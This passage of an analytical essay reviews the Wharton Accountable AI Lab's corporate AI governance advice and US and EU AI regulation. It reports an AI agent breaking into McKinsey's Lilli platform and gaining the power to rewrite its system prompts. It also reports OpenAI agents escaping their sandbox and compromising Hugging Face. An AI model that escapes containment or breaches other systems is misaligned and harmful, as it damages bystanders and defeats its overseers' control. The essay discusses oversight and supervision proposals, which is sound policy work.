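On the podcast, Tanvi Singh, who ran AI and data at the bank UBS, recommended a different remedy, which was to use specialised models rather than general ones for regulated work. Singh argued that companies can't be accountable for decisions they don't control. Singh's company, Ekta AI, sells specialised models. Owning one would let the logistics company choose the training data and decide when the model changes, but the company would still have to work out why the model ranked one person above another.

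### Amazon, Sears and McKinsey

The playbook has no step on security and barely covers AI that advises a company's own engineers. Two of Iwry's notes for the lab discuss failures in these areas.

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website failed several times in a week, once for six hours. In *Governing AI Agents*, published by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Iwry treats these failures as a warning about agents. He recommends realistic tests before deployment, senior review of AI-assisted changes to critical systems, and checks that an agent's sources are up to date.

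Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that a document for an internal Amazon meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own account.

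Iwry also wrote in the lab's note that Amazon responded by adding senior reviews for AI-assisted changes. But Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement, and told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior colleague to sign off on such changes.

Iwry's explanation of the failure is also weaker than his advice. He attributes it to language models predicting words without understanding them, and cites a coding benchmark on which the best models solved fewer than half the problems. Models have become much better at programming since then, and an outdated wiki could have misled a new employee just as easily. Amazon's more useful admission was that its systems let one engineer's error spread too far, which a company can fix without settling what language models understand.

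The other note, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), covers two security failures. A researcher found that Sears Home Services had left 3.7 million chatbot transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings in databases without passwords. Some recordings were hours long, and some had picked up household noise after the customer's call ended. In the other case, an autonomous AI agent from the security firm CodeWall used a well-known kind of database attack to break into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. In under two hours, it broke in and gained access to 46.5 million chat messages. McKinsey reported no evidence that anyone besides the researchers had reached client data.

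Iwry was just as worried that the agent found it could rewrite 95 system prompts at McKinsey, the standing instructions that tell Lilli how to answer. An attacker could have changed the advice that consultants received across the firm without touching any code. The logistics company runs the same risk, because anyone who can edit its hiring tool's instructions can change who gets an interview. Iwry therefore wants companies to restrict access to prompts, keep a record of every version and be able to undo changes, precautions that a company could miss even if it followed all six steps of the playbook.

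### Evidence that the advice works

The steps in the playbook are sensible, but Werbach offers little evidence that companies that follow them cause less harm. His examples describe what companies have set up. JP Morgan has more than twenty people working on responsible AI within its model risk group, and its head of AI policy reports to the chief executive. Salesforce opened an ethics office in 2018, and Mastercard has a governance council. He gives no figures for wrongful rejections, customer complaints or biased decisions before and after these changes.

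Such figures are hard to get. Causey told Werbach that people notice a responsible AI team's failures but not the harms it prevents. Wharton Executive Education's course *Strategies for Accountable AI* cites a McKinsey survey in which companies that paid attention to AI risks earned higher returns on AI. But well-run companies may be better at both, and the survey measured profit rather than harm. The logistics company could learn more by introducing the six steps at half its depots and comparing the error rates after a year.

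In 2025 Werbach said that even the most advanced companies wanted to know which kinds of governance the data showed to be effective, and he told The Philadelphia Citizen that the lab aimed to conduct surveys and interviews and publish reports on the state of practice. By August 2026 the lab's posts ranged from notes on new laws to *Lessons from the Responsible AI & Analytics for Insurance Workshop*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, but none reported a survey of company practice. Werbach devoted an April 2026 podcast episode to how 3,000 companies approach AI governance, but the guest was Katie Fowler of the Thomson Reuters Foundation.

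### Partners and customers

The lab invites companies and AI developers to become partners, and directs them to a staff member who handles corporate and donor relations. Wharton also sells what the lab teaches through the executive course, which costs $8,000 and lasts nine weeks. Werbach is the course's academic director, and each participant finishes by assessing the impact of an AI system. Its recorded guests include executives from Walmart and Salesforce, which is also one of the playbook's three model companies.

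These ties to companies help Werbach learn what happens inside them, which would be hard to study without their cooperation. They also give the lab reasons not to embarrass its sources. In *Accountable AI*, a webinar for alumni, Werbach (2025) described his approach as a way of "accelerating effective AI implementation". Companies can support that goal more easily than research into which AI products they should withdraw.

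The lab names no corporate partners on its website and states no rules there about disclosing their funding or letting them review research before publication. The university may have general policies that apply, but the lab doesn't point readers to any.

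## From company practice to government regulation of frontier AI, 2025 to 2026

Werbach's essay called legislation one piece of the solution, and he never offered good company practice as a replacement for law. A year later, in early 2025, he told The Philadelphia Citizen that many laws already applied to AI, both new ones and older ones that an AI system might break. He thought Congress would need a lot of time and work to pass a national AI law. But he also thought an administration that disliked regulation had a particular reason to want one, because the states would set the rules if the federal government did nothing. He expected pressure for federal preemption to grow as the states passed more laws.

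### The states and Washington

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the lab's February 2026 conference that state legislators had introduced fewer than 200 AI-related bills in 2023 and well over 1,200 in 2025, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. Most bills fail, but two of the laws that passed show how differently states approached the problem.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, addresses catastrophic risk from AI models, meaning the possibility that an AI system causes mass harm or serious economic damage. The Wharton Accountable AI Lab described it in a note as the first US statute focused squarely on AI safety. The largest developers have to publish a plan for managing such risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. California can fine a developer that breaks its plan, but because developers write their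 own plans, the law does more to enforce their commitments than to determine how strict those commitments should be.

Colorado's law regulates how AI is used. The version the legislature passed in 2024 required companies that use AI for important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It would clearly have applied to a logistics company that used a language model to rank job applicants in Colorado.

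On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on AI. According to The National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026), the order targeted state regulation, pressured states through federal funding and set out a strategy for preemption. A president can't cancel a state law by order, however. In his podcast episode *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025), Hendrix interviewed Olivier Sylvain, a Fordham law professor who had just published an article predicting that the order would fail in court.

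In April 2026 the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against Colorado's law. The Wharton Accountable AI Lab told business leaders that a patchwork of state rules was becoming a constitutional and political conflict over who gets to write the rules.

Meanwhile, the White House had asked Congress, in its National Policy Framework of 20 March 2026, for a preemptive federal law covering children's online safety, intellectual property, barriers to innovation and AI literacy among workers. According to Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), the framework also asked Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Werbach and four other Penn professors discussed the framework in a webinar on 29 April. Penn AI's announcement, *Trump's AI Policy Framework* (2026), lists preemption, privacy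 and the effects of AI on workers among the topics but doesn't give the speakers' positions.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a national framework. The Washington Legal Foundation's blog (WLF, 2026) called it the latest attempt at preemption and argued that no attempt would succeed without a bipartisan compromise.

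Werbach was right about the pressure, though it was easy to predict. It has so far produced an order, a lawsuit, a framework and a draft bill, but no statute. Part of the reason may be that state laws give companies a reason to want preemption but also give members of Congress from those states something to defend. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

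Werbach's forecast about Europe has been less accurate. He told The Philadelphia Citizen that the European Union would not step back from implementing its AI Act because the United States took a different view. In 2026 EU lawmakers reached a provisional agreement to delay several major deadlines for high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring software. The Wharton Accountable AI Lab interprets the delay as a sign that a law about fundamental rights is becoming industrial policy. The EU did step back, but it agreed to a delay rather than a repeal, and its lawmakers had reasons of their own, so Werbach wasn't entirely wrong.

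The Act's requirements for general-purpose models were already in force when Europe postponed many of its rules for how AI is used. This is roughly the opposite of what the policy panel at the lab's conference recommended.

### The interviews of August and October 2026

In the summer of 2026 the US government began intervening directly in the release of frontier models. According to an article in Lawfare, the Commerce Department imposed export controls after Anthropic released its model Fable 5 and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, and the article concludes that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought this was a good way to work.

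According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute then all announced serious containment failures involving AI agents within a few weeks. In the July case, OpenAI agents escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold them, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Werbach gave two interviews to Wharton's podcast *This Week in Business* that summer and autumn. In *Can AI Companies Regulate Themselves?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 12 August 2026), he discussed what makes AI hard to govern and the role governments should play as the technology advances, and argued that companies "can't be left to regulate themselves". In *AI Safety Has Reached a Critical Point* (Knowledge at Wharton, 7 October 2026), he discussed the growing risks of AI and why government regulation "may be necessary" to keep frontier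 AI in check.

These phrases come from Wharton's written summaries, where the school's editors give Werbach's conclusions but not his reasons or the measures he wants. The editors don't link either interview to a particular event. The Hugging Face breach happened only weeks before the first interview, so it is plausibly part of the background, but the timing doesn't show that it prompted him to speak.

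A good argument supports his conclusion, whether or not he made it in this form. When Werbach appealed to companies' self-interest in 2025, he had in mind a company ashamed that its own product had caused a disaster. At the lab's conference, executives added that customers were demanding responsible AI. Neither motive does much to protect a bystander like Hugging Face, which had not asked OpenAI's agents to do anything. A developer that works on containment for another month bears the whole delay, while strangers suffer part of the harm if an agent gets out. Under those conditions, even honest managers will tend to do too little containment work, and less still if they think a competitor is about to release first.

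### A change of emphasis

Werbach's support for government regulation of AI predates these interviews, as he had asked for legislation by about the beginning of 2024. Although he also advised companies, nothing here suggests that he ever thought voluntary measures were enough. On an earlier Wharton panel about regulation, he already listed safety among the main concerns about AI, along with governance and abuses, according to Knowledge at Wharton. After California passed a law on how chatbots interact with children, he discussed its goals, its limits and what it meant for future regulation in Knowledge at Wharton's *How California's New AI Law Seeks to Safeguard Children*.

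Werbach's playbook and executive course are mostly for companies that use AI, but his 2026 interviews are about the companies that build the most powerful models. His usual advice is less useful there. An employer can compare how often its hiring tool selects men and women, but it can't find out whether its supplier's next model will break out of a test environment. Even if it could, it would have no authority to stop the test.

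The wording also gives little sign that Werbach's position steadily hardened. "May be necessary" in October is weaker than "can't be left to regulate themselves" in August, although a summary writer's choice of verb is weak evidence either way. Werbach could call for regulation now without giving up his 1997 advice that regulators shouldn't act on speculation about what a service might do, because by August 2026 the agents had already broken into another company's systems.

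### Chilson's hammer

On the conference's policy panel, Chilson and Alex Engler, who runs the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy, argued for regulating AI by application, with separate rules for uses such as hiring, housing and insurance instead of broad rules for the underlying models. Chilson compared AI to a hammer. He said that nobody requires hammer makers to ensure their product can't injure anyone, and that a hammer that met such a requirement would be much worse at driving nails.

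Engler thought regulators write better rules when they deal with one kind of algorithm at a time, because an algorithm that values houses and one that sorts college applications can do quite different kinds of damage. In hiring, for example, employment lawyers have spent decades working out when a selection method is related to the job, and they can apply that work to a language model without deciding what the model is in general. A rule for the model itself would have to cover the same software when it ranks applicants and when it writes birthday cards. Engler also complained that EU lawmakers had hastily added provisions on large foundation models to the AI Act after ChatGPT appeared.

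Neither speaker thought the existing state laws were a good system. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Engler defended the patchwork only as better than "functionally no governance".

The hammer analogy doesn't cover what a model does inside the company that built it, before anyone has applied it to anything. The agents that compromised Hugging Face weren't helping an employer hire or an insurer set a premium, so no regulator of hiring or insurance would have had reason to inspect them beforehand. Chilson and Engler spoke in February, five months before the breach, and their argument is still persuasive for the harms they discussed. Laws against computer intrusion might cover the damage afterwards, but they wouldn't specify how secure a developer's sandbox has to be.

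Werbach moderated the other panel that morning, and the Initiative doesn't report his view of this one. His advice to companies fits application-level regulation fairly well, since the first step of his playbook is to define what a system is for, but his statements about frontier AI fit it less well.

### Supervision on the model of banks

Peter Conti-Brown, a professor of financial regulation at Wharton who is affiliated with the lab, has proposed bank-style supervision and stress tests for the companies that build the models. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* (2026), published a week after Werbach's August interview, he explained how these measures could help manage the risks of increasingly powerful AI companies.

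Bank supervision differs from ordinary regulation. A regulator publishes a rule, such as a minimum amount of capital, and punishes banks that break it. A supervisor sends examiners into the bank to read its internal records and question its managers. The examiners can tell the bank to fix a weakness that no rule mentions, and they do most of this work in private. In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta describe supervision as the government and banks managing financial risk together, and their theory centres on the choice between fixed rules and official discretion.

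A stress test is one of the supervisor's tools. The Federal Reserve invents a severe recession, with high unemployment and collapsing property prices, and estimates how much each large bank would lose. If a bank would end up with too little capital, it has to hold more or pay its shareholders less. An AI version might start from an agent that has obtained a stolen password and is trying to leave its sandbox. The supervisor would measure how long the developer took to notice and check whether anyone could shut the agent down. A developer that failed could not give its agents internet access until it passed.

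This approach has an advantage for frontier AI because statutes take years to write and models change every few months. An examiner inside the company could ask about a model before its release and change the questions as models changed. Developers might also tell an examiner in confidence about a near miss that they would never publish.

Bank supervision did not prevent the failures of spring 2023, when regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026), by former Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo, ranks them respectively as the third, fourth and second largest bank failures in US history by nominal assets. The Fed's own review found that its supervisors were slow to see how vulnerable Silicon Valley Bank was and slow to make it change once they did. Supervisors with discretion can act without waiting for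 a rule, but they can also put off confronting a company that is growing fast and making money.

AI supervisors would start with less information than bank examiners, who have records from many recessions and can express the result of a stress test in dollars of capital. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much containment is enough, so a developer that failed a test could dispute what the test measured. Supervision could still be useful, since an examiner doesn't need a theory of catastrophic risk to check whether a company logs what its agents do. But early stress tests would deserve less confidence than the banking comparison suggests.

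Werbach is closer to this proposal than to any other in the debate. His CV lists a work in progress with Conti-Brown called "Supervising Risk: A New Deal for Artificial Intelligence", and the two published a commentary in The Wall Street Journal on 18 May 2026, according to Knowledge at Wharton. In 2023 Werbach and David Zaring published an article called "Systemically Important Technology", a title that echoes the label financial regulators give to institutions whose failure could bring down others. He is evidently interested in borrowing from financial regulation, but it is less clear whether he supports stress tests in particular.

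The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) noted that by September the Trump administration was reportedly considering a body for frontier AI like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation of securities brokers that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The article in Lawfare recommends formally replacing the summer's improvised restrictions with such a body. It could also suit the White House, which had asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body, because the rule-writers would formally be private.

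Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, objects that nobody has written the textbook for AI policy yet. The small number of AI companies is also a problem. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can expect to write the rules, whereas the handful of companies that build frontier models would be writing rules for themselves and their closest competitors. Werbach's statement that companies can't be left to regulate themselves doesn't quite rule out a body like FINRA for AI, since a government agency would oversee it, but much would depend on how often that agency overruled it.
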